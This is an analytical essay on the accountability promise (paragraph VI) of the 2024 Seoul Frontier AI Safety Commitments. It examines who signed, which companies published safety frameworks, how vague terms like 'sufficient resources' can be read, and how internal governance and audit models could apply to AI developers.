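# The Seoul commitment to internal accountability frameworks: what it asks of AI companies and how to judge it

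## The Seoul commitments and where the accountability promise sits in them

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies that develop large AI models agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short. The summit's joint hosts, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, had secured the agreement. The companies promised to assess their most capable models for severe risks, to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and to hold back any model they could not keep under that limit. The document has eight paragraphs, numbered I to VIII, under three outcomes. The accountability promise is paragraph VI, the only one under Outcome 2. In it the companies promise to organise themselves to keep the earlier promises, with people responsible for the work and enough resources to do it.

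Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. A safety framework is a company's public document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Seoul was the second summit in the series, after the one Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the last day at Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union, by the count of the law firm Freshfields, separately agreed to aim to develop shared risk thresholds. Their ministerial statement is easy to confuse with the companies' commitments because both cover thresholds and severe risks, but only the companies agreed to paragraph VI.

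### Who signed, and what kind of promise they made

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release for the day, lists the original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Most are American. Zhipu is Chinese, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung are South Korean, Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian.

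The list of signatories has since grown. The update log on the official page for the text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that officials added organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a running list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which now has twenty names. The four that were not in the original press release are the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and NVIDIA. Some large developers have not signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of the nine leading companies covered in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology.

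The signatories call their commitments voluntary in the opening lines, and the text names no body to check on them and no penalty for a company that falls short. Lawyers call texts like this soft law, meaning written standards of conduct that no court enforces directly. A court might still consider a public promise when deciding whether a company misled its customers or investors. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the full text in an online archive of AI laws and policies, is labeled as proposed by a private company and not yet enacted. These usual categories fit the document badly, because it contains nothing for a legislature to enact.

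Several people who welcomed the commitments in 2024 expected law to follow. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK government release that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, hoped it would lay a foundation for domestic regulation. To some extent it has. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI developers edit their safety frameworks, Zhu (2026) points out that the European Union and California now treat these frameworks as instruments of accountability. Since 1 January 2026 a California statute has required large developers to publish a safety framework, so a single document can now fulfil both a voluntary pledge and a legal duty.

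The signatories also wrote that the science was still developing and that their approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve in the future". They promised to be open about any such change and to give their reasons in public updates. A company that revises its methods therefore keeps to the commitments on this point only if it publicly explains why.

### Which models the commitments cover

The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the signatories define as powerful general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that counted as frontier AI in May 2024 would be far behind by now. A developer whose best model trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier AI and that paragraphs I to VIII therefore don't currently apply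 to it. The text doesn't specify how close a model must come to "match" the most advanced ones, or who decides.

Zhu found that in March 2025 Meta replaced its safety framework file with an edited one under the same version number. The edit removed the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework covered only models that exceed the current frontier. A model that only equaled its rivals' best would fall under the Seoul definition but not under that version of Meta's framework.

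### The three outcomes

The table summarizes each paragraph in one line, in the order of the text. In it, a mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What signatories undertake to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess the risks of a model across its life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
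| | II | Set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights |
| | IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| | V | Keep investing in their ability to do all of the above |
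| 2. Be accountable | VI | Adhere to I to V, by means that include internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources |
| 3. Be transparent to outsiders | VII | Report publicly on how they are carrying out I to VI, with exceptions for added risk and sensitive commercial information |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it |

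Paragraphs I to IV describe one procedure. A company measures what a model could do, compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand, applies mitigations, and checks whether the remaining risk falls below the threshold. If no mitigation is enough, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, and Bengio particularly welcomed it in the press release. How much it constrains a company depends on paragraph II, because each company sets its own thresholds. In that paragraph, the signatories agreed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, to explain how they chose the thresholds, and to give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. A note at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

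Outcome 3 is less strict. A company can withhold information under paragraph VII if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government. Because paragraph VIII includes the phrase "if at all", a company could comply by explaining that no outsider is involved.

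Outside the numbered paragraphs, the signatories also affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats, and tools that help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. Paragraph VI does not cover these practices, because it refers back only to paragraphs I to V.

### Paragraph VI

The paragraph is a single sentence of 28 words. Signatories will "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V ...". "To do so" refers to adhering, so the roles and resources are means of meeting the commitments in paragraphs I to V.

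The commitments use the word "framework" in two ways. The safety framework is the document that each company promised to publish before Paris. It mainly sets out what to test models for, where the thresholds lie, and what happens when a model crosses one. The "internal accountability and governance frameworks" of paragraph VI are arrangements inside the company, such as who reports to whom and who signs off a release. The signatories did not promise to publish these arrangements as such, but paragraph VII covers them because it extends to the implementation of paragraph VI, with the exceptions already described. In practice the two overlap, because companies tend to describe some of their internal governance in the safety framework.

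In its press release, the UK government described the commitment more firmly, saying the companies had committed to "ensuring accountable governance structures". That sounds like a result that a company either has or lacks. The signatories actually agreed to develop and review frameworks and to assign people and resources, which is a looser commitment, though how much looser depends on the meaning of words such as "sufficient".

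### The deadline, and who met it

Safety frameworks predate the Seoul summit. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies announced the Seoul commitments. Naver published its framework in June 2024, and Magic published its own in July.

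According to Zhu, who collected every public version of these frameworks with its date, seven companies published their first in February 2025, the month of the deadline: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. The xAI document of 10 February was a draft, and NVIDIA's is dated 17 February, six days after the Paris summit closed. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published something by the time the summit ended. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not.

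The total has not changed since. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least twelve, more than double the earlier number. In September 2026 Zhu found the same twelve. That leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one: the six from the original list and two that joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax. According to METR, IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

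The cluster of frameworks published in February 2025 suggests that a fixed date prompted companies that were willing to act. This is weak evidence, since some of the seven might have published anyway, and the date did not prompt every company. A published framework also may not address every paragraph of the commitments. METR found thresholds based on dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve, although the Seoul text also permits other kinds of thresholds.

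The promise to publish a safety framework is easy to check because it specified a document and a deadline. Mistral signed in May 2024, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither it nor Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, had a safety framework, on evidence up to June 2026. Paragraph VI specifies neither a document nor a deadline, and it concerns how a company runs itself, most of which outsiders never see. Even the published frameworks are hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined all twelve and found many commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether the companies have kept them. An internal committee or a budget is harder still to inspect, and almost any large company could point to a governance document and some staff. If that were enough to keep the promise, no signatory could fail, so judging it requires specifying what a company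 would have to do, or fail to do, to break it.

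## What the wording requires, permits and leaves open

Outcome 2 begins with a general statement that organisations "are accountable for safely developing and deploying" their frontier models. Paragraph VI, introduced by "They will", has "adhere" as its main verb and lists the frameworks, roles and resources after "including by", as means of adhering. How much a company has committed to do depends largely on how these means relate to the verb.

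### The main verb and the means

Because the promise is to adhere, a company that knowingly releases a model over one of its own thresholds breaks paragraph VI as well as paragraph IV, even if its internal organisation has no faults. A company can also break paragraph VI while keeping paragraphs I to V. For example, a developer's models might all go through proper risk assessments only because one conscientious researcher insists on it, with no written arrangement and no assigned post. That developer has adhered so far, but not by the means it promised to use.

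The word "adhere" arguably adds nothing, because a company that has made five promises takes on no new duty by promising to keep them. But lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every part of a text some effect, so if "adhere" adds little, the frameworks, roles and resources must add something. If any document and any budget counted, paragraph VI would add nothing to the five promises.

"Including" normally introduces part of a larger whole, so the signatories must use the means they listed, but those means may not be enough. A company that skips its own risk assessments cannot defend itself by pointing to its governance framework, responsible executive and large budget.

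The closing words, "to do so", most naturally refer to "adhere". They could also refer to the nearer verbs, "developing and continuously reviewing", in which case a company would need only enough staff and money to write its governance documents and keep them current, and would not have promised to fund safety testing. The first reading is better, because nothing else in Outcome 2 suggests that the signatories cared about the documents for their own sake.

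Paragraph VI refers only to commitments "I-V", so it doesn't cover paragraphs VII and VIII, on transparency. A company that publishes nothing about its internal governance may be breaking paragraph VII, but it isn't breaking paragraph VI, which doesn't require it to assign anyone to public reporting. Paragraph VI does cover paragraph V, and the two overlap oddly because V is itself a promise to keep investing in the ability to carry out I to IV. But a company can invest in better methods without funding its current work. If it spends heavily on inventing new tests but leaves nobody to run the existing ones, it has arguably kept paragraph V and broken paragraph VI.

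Paragraph VI has no deadline. The Paris summit date applied only to publishing a safety framework, and "developing" has no end point, so a company still drafting its governance arrangements in late 2026 could argue that it is developing them. The main verb, "adhere", weakens that defence, because a company can't adhere to a promise about release decisions without some arrangement for making them. In practice, it needs that arrangement by the first decision that paragraphs I to V govern. A developer that already had a frontier model in May 2024 therefore needed one immediately.

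Outcome 2 states what the signatories are accountable for but not to whom, even though scholars of accountability usually look for someone who can demand an explanation and act on it. The word "internal" suggests that staff answer to managers, and managers to the chief executive or the board. But the wording would still allow a chief executive who answers to nobody on safety.

### Whether the internal frameworks belong in the published one

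A company's safety framework and its internal accountability and governance frameworks are different things in principle, but there is conflicting evidence in the wording about how far they overlap. In AGORA's copy, paragraph VIII refers to each company's "safety framework (as described under I-VI)". If the safety framework covers paragraph VI, it should include something about internal governance. The opening lines also suggest this, because in them the companies undertake to develop AI in accordance with all the commitments and to publish a safety framework to demonstrate how they have done so.

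The word "internal" and a plural support the opposite reading. The opening lines and paragraph VIII refer to one safety framework per company, even though the grammatical subject is "organisations". Paragraph VI has the same subject but uses "frameworks". This is slight evidence, since drafters are often careless with plurals, but it fits how people in the field use the term "safety framework". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safety frameworks without including who inside the company makes the decisions.

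These signs are compatible if the published framework has to describe the internal arrangements but doesn't have to contain them. A company could then publish an outline and keep its committee rules, job descriptions and budgets private. If the published framework didn't mention governance, that would count against the company, but mainly as a failure to demonstrate its arrangements, which might still exist. A well-written governance chapter doesn't prove that the arrangements it describes exist.

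### Ambiguous, vague and contestable words

Philosophers of law distinguish several ways wording can leave a question open, and paragraph VI has examples of most of them. A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings and the reader has to choose between them. "To do so" and "frameworks" are both ambiguous. Context usually shows which meaning is intended. In *Defining Legal Vagueness*, a study of an EU directive on environmental assessment, Anesa (2014) gives the example of "coke", which plainly means the fuel when it appears in a list of mineral industries.

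Vagueness is harder to resolve. Waldron (1994), in *Vagueness in law and language*, as quoted by Anesa, calls a word vague if its users typically can't decide whether it applies to certain cases, and understand that this is because of the word's meaning and not missing facts. "Sufficient" is the clearest example in paragraph VI. Endicott (1997), in his Oxford thesis, *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, says the mark of vagueness is that a word seems to tolerate tiny changes. A bald man who grows one hair is still bald. Similarly, if a safety team of forty people can comfortably run every test its company has promised, it is still sufficient after losing one hour of one person's week. By that reasoning, repeated often enough, a team of nobody would be sufficient, which is absurd, yet no single hour made the difference. So a critic can't name the exact staffing level at which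 a company breaks its promise, but the company can't conclude that every level will do, because having no staff is clearly insufficient.

Different kinds of resources also have no common unit. Endicott borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a choice between a teaching job with shorter hours and a legal job with higher pay, where there may be no answer to which is better overall. Similarly, if one developer gives its safety team many researchers and two weeks before each release, and another gives a small team three months, neither has clearly provided more. But Endicott points out that an option that is better in every respect is better overall. So a company that cuts its team's people, computing power and time all at once has cut its resources, however the three are weighed.

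Adding numbers to the commitment would not settle every case. Endicott gives the example of an Ontario regulation that forbade people to take a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long, and asks about a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below. Similarly, if companies had promised in Seoul to put a fixed share of staff on safety work, it would be unclear how to count an engineer who spends half the week on it. The 2024 promise to assign "roles" also does not settle whether a company has assigned a role if it leaves the monitoring of thresholds to an AI system, with no employee answerable for the results.

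"Accountability" and "governance" raise a different difficulty because they are contestable. According to a passage Anesa quotes from Endicott's later book, *Vagueness in Law* (2000), a word is contestable if people who know all the facts can reasonably disagree about whether it applies. After studying a company's full organisation chart, one observer could think it has internal accountability because named managers answer to the chief executive, while another could think it has none until they answer to somebody with no stake in the launch. More facts about the company would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what counts as accountability.

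Courts often have to apply such words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts a speed limit with a ban on careless driving, where lawmakers deliberately leave the people who apply the rule to decide how much care a driver owes. Courts rely heavily on a law's purpose, even when its words are plainer. In the 1951 English case *Garner v Burr*, Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind his tractor. The law required pneumatic tyres on any "vehicle". The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court decided that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, which Parliament had passed partly to protect road surfaces. A likely reason for the acquittal, according to the encyclopedia, was the principle that nobody should face criminal liability unless the law imposes it unequivocally.

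Similarly, the words "to do so" in paragraph VI express its purpose. No signatory faces prosecution, so the case for a narrow reading is weaker than it was for Burr. It still has some force, because the companies agreed only to these words.

Endicott notes that people also call a promise vague in an everyday sense, when it lacks useful detail. The commitment is vague in this sense because it sets no deadline and names no overseer. A reader can form a view about what is sufficient from the purpose of paragraph VI, but interpretation cannot supply a deadline that the text does not state.

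### Obligation, precision and delegation

A rule can also be soft for reasons that have little to do with its wording. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, grade international rules on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it demands, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given others to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes. They mainly had agreements between states in mind, but their definitions extend to other actors, and the scales fit a promise by companies well enough.

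The signatories use the language of firm promises, saying that they "undertake" and "will" do things, but they call the promises voluntary. Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation runs from an unconditional obligation down to an explicit denial of any intent to be legally bound, and a text that its own parties call voluntary belongs close to the bottom. Abbott and colleagues also treat escape clauses as a way to soften an obligation, and the signatories' statement that their approaches may evolve works as a mild one. A non-binding promise gives people no legal claim, but they can still argue that a company has broken it and put political pressure on the company.

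The precision scale has five steps, from rules that leave only narrow issues of interpretation down to provisions so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. The second-lowest step covers standards that mean something only in relation to a specific situation. Paragraph VI's requirements for frameworks, roles and resources belong there rather than on the lowest step, because a company with no arrangement, no assigned staff and no budget would clearly fail them. An imprecise duty can still be demanding. Abbott and colleagues observe that a rule to drive slowly may produce slower driving than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers who normally do 50 take "slowly" to mean slower than usual. A company that takes "sufficient" seriously may likewise do more than one that only has to appoint a safety officer.

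Paragraph VI is weakest on delegation. The signatories gave no court, regulator or panel the authority to interpret it. Imprecise rules can work well where such a body exists. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade in very general words, and courts and agencies have made its meaning increasingly precise through precedent. Where there is no such body, Abbott and colleagues note, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Each signatory therefore decides in the first instance what "sufficient" means for itself, and outsiders who disagree can only argue against its interpretation.

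Paragraph VI thus scores low on every scale, like the Group of 7 and the balance of power in the paper's table of examples. Agreements sometimes move up these scales. The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general, and two years later states added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise rules. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have since moved in a similar direction on AI.

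### What the earlier texts suggest

The UK government had written about internal accountability before Seoul, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Published on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, it set out a menu of nine safety processes for AI developers. One of them, responsible capability scaling, closely resembles the later safety frameworks. The last of its seven practices is to commit to "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms", alongside external verification. The document suggests that a company's board might sign off its scaling policy and that named individuals might be accountable for key decisions. It also calls for internal checks and balances, which might include separating roles within risk management, and gives record-keeping and independent audits as further examples. Elsewhere it proposes that companies tell the government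 how their internal governance works and update the information, perhaps every twelve months.

Paragraph VI repeats the menu's phrase almost word for word, with "frameworks" in place of "mechanisms". It omits the word "robust", the board, the named individuals and the separation of roles. External verification has moved to paragraph VIII and is now optional. Paragraph VI also adds continuous review and sufficient resources, which are not in the menu's governance practice.

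Other forerunners are less help. The UK government named two in its press release of 21 May 2024, the American voluntary commitments and the Hiroshima code of conduct. Leading companies made the American commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the UK menu lists six processes that came from them:

- model evaluations and red-teaming
- information sharing
- security for model weights
- reporting of vulnerabilities
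- labels for AI-generated material
- research on risks

None of these concerns internal governance. The Seoul signatories covered the same topics in a list of good practices outside the numbered paragraphs, so paragraph VI added to what the American companies had already promised. The Hiroshima code, which the G7 governments issued on 30 October 2023, is closer to paragraph VI. It asks organisations to develop, implement and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management. Paragraph VI does not ask for disclosure, because the Seoul drafters covered that separately in paragraph VII.

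The loss of the menu's specifics can naturally be read as support for a narrow reading. The same government had the stronger wording less than seven months earlier, yet the final text keeps only the general phrase. According to Abbott and colleagues, imprecision in international agreements is usually deliberate, and some of the sixteen companies could plausibly have rejected requirements for board sign-off or named individuals. On this view, reading those requirements into paragraph VI holds the companies to something they never promised.

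The Seoul text's omission of board sign-off may not reflect a decision against it. The October 2023 menu lists board sign-off only as something accountability mechanisms "may include", and it does not mandate any combination of policies. Optional items could drop out of a much shorter text without anyone rejecting them. The rest of the Seoul text is just as general, with no named tests in paragraph I and no numbers in paragraph II. The signatories also differ in form, so board sign-off has a clearer meaning at Samsung Electronics, a listed company, than at the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi.

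The drafters wrote a separate paragraph on outside involvement and included the words "if at all", so the lack of an outside auditor can't be a breach. They didn't mention board sign-off, named individuals or separate roles. A company can therefore keep its promise without those particular measures, but it may still need something that serves the same purpose.

The press release, the other piece of evidence from the time, uses the firmer phrase "accountable governance structures", which suggests that the arrangements have to work. But the companies made the promise and the government only announced it, and a press office has reasons to make an agreement sound firm. The companies' own comments in the release give the phrase little support. Of the signatories that commented, only IBM and G42 mentioned accountability or governance, and both did so in passing.

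### Three readings

Paragraph VI therefore allows a minimal, a middle and a demanding reading. These labels are unofficial.

On the minimal reading, any written arrangement, any assigned staff and any budget satisfy the paragraph. This reading respects the voluntary character of the commitments and each company's freedom to organise itself. It also explains the loss of "robust" and how such different companies could all agree. But it fits poorly with the remaining words, because "sufficient" has to mean more than "some", and "continuously reviewing" asks for more than writing a document and filing it away. A defender could reply that organisations sometimes use many words to promise very little. Abbott and colleagues cite the US State Department's guidance that very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intent not to be legally bound. But that guidance is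 about whether a promise is legally binding, and an unenforceable promise can still have content.

On the middle reading, the arrangement, the staff and the budget must be able to carry out paragraphs I to V. This reading takes the standard for "sufficient" from the sentence itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on the security of model weights. Paragraph III includes security for unreleased weights, so on this reading a company with a good security policy but too few engineers to carry it out would be in breach.

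The main objection to the middle reading is that companies write their own thresholds and processes. A company with a modest safety framework needs only modest resources, and one that promises more is easier to fault. That is true, and it means the middle reading measures a company partly against its own promises. But every signatory also accepted the basic steps in paragraphs I to IV, which set a minimum however modest its own framework. It is also hard for outsiders to see whether a team can do its job, but the duty exists whether or not anyone can prove a breach.

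A company can keep its promise in Paragraph IV to hold back a model only if somebody inside it has the authority to stop a release. On the middle reading, that person may be a chief executive who wants the launch.

The demanding reading adds independence, meaning that people with no stake in a release must be able to challenge the risk assessment, audit the process and stop the launch. The heading of Outcome 2 lends this some support, since a company that answers only to itself is only weakly accountable. There is also a good practical argument for it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a paper by Jonas Schuett, who holds that frontier developers need internal audit to check that they comply with their own commitments, because pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. "If at all"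 in paragraph VIII doesn't count against this reading, because it concerns outsiders and an audit team can be internal. However, none of the 28 words mentions independence, audit or challenge, although the drafters had a text that did mention audits and separate roles.

The middle reading fits the wording best. The demanding reading better describes what a careful company would do, although parts of it may turn out to be necessary in a particular company. If the only person who can stop a release has a bonus that depends on the launch date, and has already approved one model that was over a threshold, the company has shown that it can't reliably keep paragraph IV with its present arrangement. The middle reading then requires it to give that power to someone else. Independence is required here as a means of keeping the commitment, whether or not the text itself asks for it.

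The table applies the middle reading to the key words. People who know the facts could reasonably disagree about the cases in the borderline column.

| Key words | Clearly enough | Borderline | Clearly a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V" | The company assesses each model before release, compares the results with its thresholds and follows its own process when a model reaches one | It assesses a near-final version and then releases a slightly different one | It releases a model that it knows to be over a threshold, with no further mitigation |
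| "developing" | Written arrangements are in force and staff follow them | Staff follow a draft that the leadership has not yet adopted | Two years after signing, with several frontier models released, the company has only a statement of principles |
| "continuously reviewing" | The company reviews the arrangements on a schedule and after serious incidents | It reviews them once a year but releases a new frontier model every few months | Nobody has looked at them since adoption, although the models and the organisation have changed |
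| "internal accountability and governance frameworks" | The arrangements set out who decides on a release, who reports to whom and what happens when someone ignores the process | They give the decision to a committee but do not cover disagreement among its members | The only document is a code of ethics that assigns no decisions to anyone |
| "assigning roles, responsibilities" | Specific people hold the duties under each of paragraphs I to V and know that they do | One executive holds all the duties while also running product launches | Nobody in the company can name the person who monitors the thresholds |
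| "sufficient resources to do so" | The safety team has the people, computing power and time to finish every promised test before release | The team finishes on time only by running narrower tests than it had planned | The team repeatedly warns that it cannot run the promised tests, and the company releases the models anyway |

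## Checking whether roles and responsibilities are assigned

Paragraph VI mentions both "accountability" and "responsibilities", which mean different things. An engineer whose job is to run a company's safety tests has a responsibility. She is accountable for it only if somebody can ask her why she skipped a test and can act on the answer.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens devised the definition to assess whether EU institutions are accountable, but it also works inside a company, where the actor can be an individual and the forum can be that person's superior.

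The definition is deliberately narrow because people often use "accountable" as praise and can disagree about what earns it. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An outsider checking for the mechanism can look for a person who must explain their actions, someone who may question them, and possible consequences.

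Scholars disagree about whether the last part, consequences, is necessary. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only passing on information, but the forum need never have used its power to impose them. Consequences can range from a damaged reputation to a veto, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, a national audit office usually can't force a ministry to change, but parliament can put pressure on the minister after the auditors report.

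### Who can be the forum inside a company

Ordinary line management already meets the definition. The engineer answers to the head of testing, who answers to an executive, who answers to the chief executive. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability and notes that middle managers are actors towards their superiors and forums towards their subordinates.

If the chief executive decides on releases, somebody else has to be able to question that decision, and inside a company only the board can do that. If the chief executive controls the board, the same person explains the decision and judges the explanation. Bovens mentions in a footnote that officials can be accountable to their own conscience, but that fails his own test, which requires a relationship between two parties. Internal accountability in such a company therefore doesn't reach the person who makes the largest decisions.

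A board with the formal power to dismiss the chief executive may still be a weak accountability forum. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. After an outcry from staff and the public, several directors had to resign instead.

Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, but a release review happens before the release. He does allow for cases like that of a minister who has to justify a position to parliament before going to Brussels, and who may have to change it if parliament isn't convinced. A release review is similar if the person who wants the release has to defend it and the reviewers' opinion can change the outcome.

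### What an assignment has to settle

Paragraphs I to IV involve at least five decisions: whether the risk assessment is complete, where the thresholds lie, which safeguards to apply, whether to release the model, and when to halt its development or withdraw it. Each should have an owner because unowned work tends to go undone without anybody noticing. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes several ways this happens. Nobody may have the job, two teams may each assume that the other has it, or the person who has it may lack the time, information or expertise. Companies probably leave out the halting decision most easily because, unlike a launch, a halt has no scheduled date and comes up only when something goes wrong. The minimal reading requires only that somebody has some safety duty. The middle and demanding readings require an owner for each of the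 five decisions, though one person may own several.

The owner can be a committee or an individual. Committees suit decisions that need several kinds of expertise, and a chief executive can't replace five people as quietly as one. But outsiders, and sometimes insiders, then struggle to work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. People join a committee after it has made its rules and leave before anyone sees the results, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He thinks the most morally adequate approach is to judge each official on their own contribution, since staff then can't hide behind the boss and the boss doesn't have to take all the blame. Schuett likewise advises against splitting final responsibility between executives. Still, none of the three readings requires a company to prefer an individual, and on the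 middle reading a committee is enough if it has a rule for ending disagreements.

It is hard to decide whether the people who judge risk should have authority over releases or only give advice. A risk team with a veto shares responsibility for every release, so it may judge its own past approvals too kindly. Advisers without a veto can be blunter, but their advice is easy to ignore in the week before a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) has six checks under the heading of advice and challenge, including an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, a committee that advises management, and people who can challenge management's decisions. It gives an advisory committee the same weight as a risk officer, and none of the six checks covers the power to stop a release.

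Under Bovens's definition, an advisory committee can still be a forum if its objections reach a board that will act on them. The middle reading allows purely advisory bodies as long as someone, possibly the chief executive, can halt a model. The demanding reading requires that person to have no stake in the launch.

Owners make mistakes, so somebody should be able to overrule them, but overruling a halt is riskier than overruling a clearance. If the safety lead clears a model and the chief executive holds it back, the company does not risk breaching paragraph IV. If the safety lead halts a model and the chief executive releases it, whether the company keeps its promise depends on the chief executive's reasons. With little effort, a company can guard against bad reasons by requiring the chief executive to write down the reasons for the release and send them to the board. The middle reading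 allows overruling on matters of judgement, such as whether an ambiguous test result shows that a model has crossed a threshold, but not a rule that lets anyone release a model that has crossed one. On the demanding reading, only people outside the launch should be able to lift a halt.

The readings also differ on who must check that the owners do their jobs. The minimal reading requires no check. On the middle reading, managers can do it if they would find out about a missed assessment. The demanding reading requires an independent check, which most large companies outside AI have a standard way of providing.

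### The three lines model and internal audit

The three lines model divides risk management among people who take risks, people who advise and challenge them, and people who audit both groups. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett finds a similar approach in a 1999 paper by the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision. Schuett says the model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators also began to pay more attention to banks' chief risk officers. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional body, published the current version, the *Three Lines Model*, in 2020. It makes the governing body, usually a board of directors, ultimately accountable for governance.

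Schuett applied the model to AI developers. The risk-takers are research leads and product managers, and ultimate responsibility lies with a single executive such as the chief technology officer. The advisers and challengers are mainly a risk management team and the lawyers. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports to the board.

A job title alone doesn't show whether someone is a risk-taker or an adviser. Lawyers who only write opinions are advisers, while those responsible for ensuring compliance belong with the risk-takers. Schuett also puts a head of alignment, whose teams research how to make models behave as intended, among the risk-takers. He is wary of giving the adviser's job to safety, ethics or policy teams because they rarely see risk management as their responsibility. This matters particularly for AI developers, because a "safety team" may build the safeguards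 and then judge whether they are good enough.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better, though one of the studies rests on a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany and measured whether managers thought risk had fallen. Critics say the model gives a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and that advisers may see only what the risk-takers choose to show them. Companies still need someone to check how they manage risk, but adopting the model doesn't show that their risks are under control.

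Internal audit, in this technical sense, is a team independent of management that reports directly to the board. Besides the cost of a pause, which tempts companies to comply only superficially, Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) gives two more reasons for developers to have one. First, non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, and a chief auditor can tell it how far to trust that estimate. Second, auditors can hear from whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose research lead threatens dismissal for raising a concern about a model.

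Schuett accepts that executives may find informal ways to influence the auditors and that few people know both auditing and AI. Most big technology companies already have audit teams, but these often neglect the risks AI poses to society. In late 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was auditing whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*).

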